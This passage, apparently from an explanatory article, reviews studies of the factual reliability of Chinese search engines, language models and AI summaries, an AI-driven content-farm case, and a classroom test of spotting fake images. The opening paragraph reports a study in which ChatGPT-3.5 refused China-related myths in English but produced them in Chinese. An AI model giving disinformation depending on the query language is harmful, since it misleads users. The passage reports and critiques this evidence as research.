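Chinese readers can't easily solve the problem by switching to American models. Access is restricted, and Wang (2023) reported in *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English* that the model generally refused to repeat China-related myths in English but produced them in Chinese. That test used seven prompts per language, and the model is now obsolete.

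### Everyday questions

Most searches are not about dissidents. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs. The systems were three search engines, three language models without web access and the AI summaries in three search engines. The search engine tests simulated a hurried user who accepts the first result that gives a clear answer.

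| | Search engines | Language models | AI summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the answer was definite | 74–75% | 73–79% | 74% |
| Correct, counting "uncertain" as wrong | 62–72% | 34–55% | 56–61% |
| Correct when the truth was "yes" | over 88% | over 77% | over 82% |
| Correct when the truth was "no" | 32–45% | under 65% | under 60% |

The last two rows also leave out uncertain answers. The right answer was "yes" for 69% of the questions, so a program that always said yes would have nearly matched the result in the first row.

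The weakness on "no" questions matters most for rumours. Someone who checks a false rumour by asking whether it is true needs the answer "no", and the search engines gave hurried users the wrong answer more often than the right one. More than half of the questions concerned health, so the results provide little evidence about public affairs. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to prepare the answer key and then tested the same model, but it got no obvious benefit and had the lowest score in the first row.

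Machine-written text could make reliable information harder to find. Wang and Feng cite a Chinese police case in which one man ran 842 accounts and used AI to produce 4,000 to 7,000 pieces a day, earning about 10,000 yuan daily. They contrast this with the months of work behind the tanker investigation. Models can help a reporter analyse data, but that investigation also required someone to follow the trucks.

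Wang's classroom exercise in Nanjing tested whether people can tell true pictures from fake ones. Two of eight groups found the one true picture among five. The fakes included the Hollywood sign on fire, a well-known doctor selling goods on a livestream and a small boy under earthquake rubble in Tibet. The true picture showed the actor Daniel Wu announcing that he would sell online English lessons. Fact-checkers had already exposed the fakes that the other six groups picked, and state television had debunked the picture of the boy about two months earlier.

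Wang and Feng conclude that the corrections hadn't reached even well-educated readers, which would fit Fang's complaint about how hard it is to get good work to readers. But guessing would have produced a similar score. The groups also came from a single class, one confident student could have decided a group's answer, and the result depends heavily on which five pictures Wang chose. The exercise had no comparison with older kinds of fakes, so it can't show that AI made the task harder.
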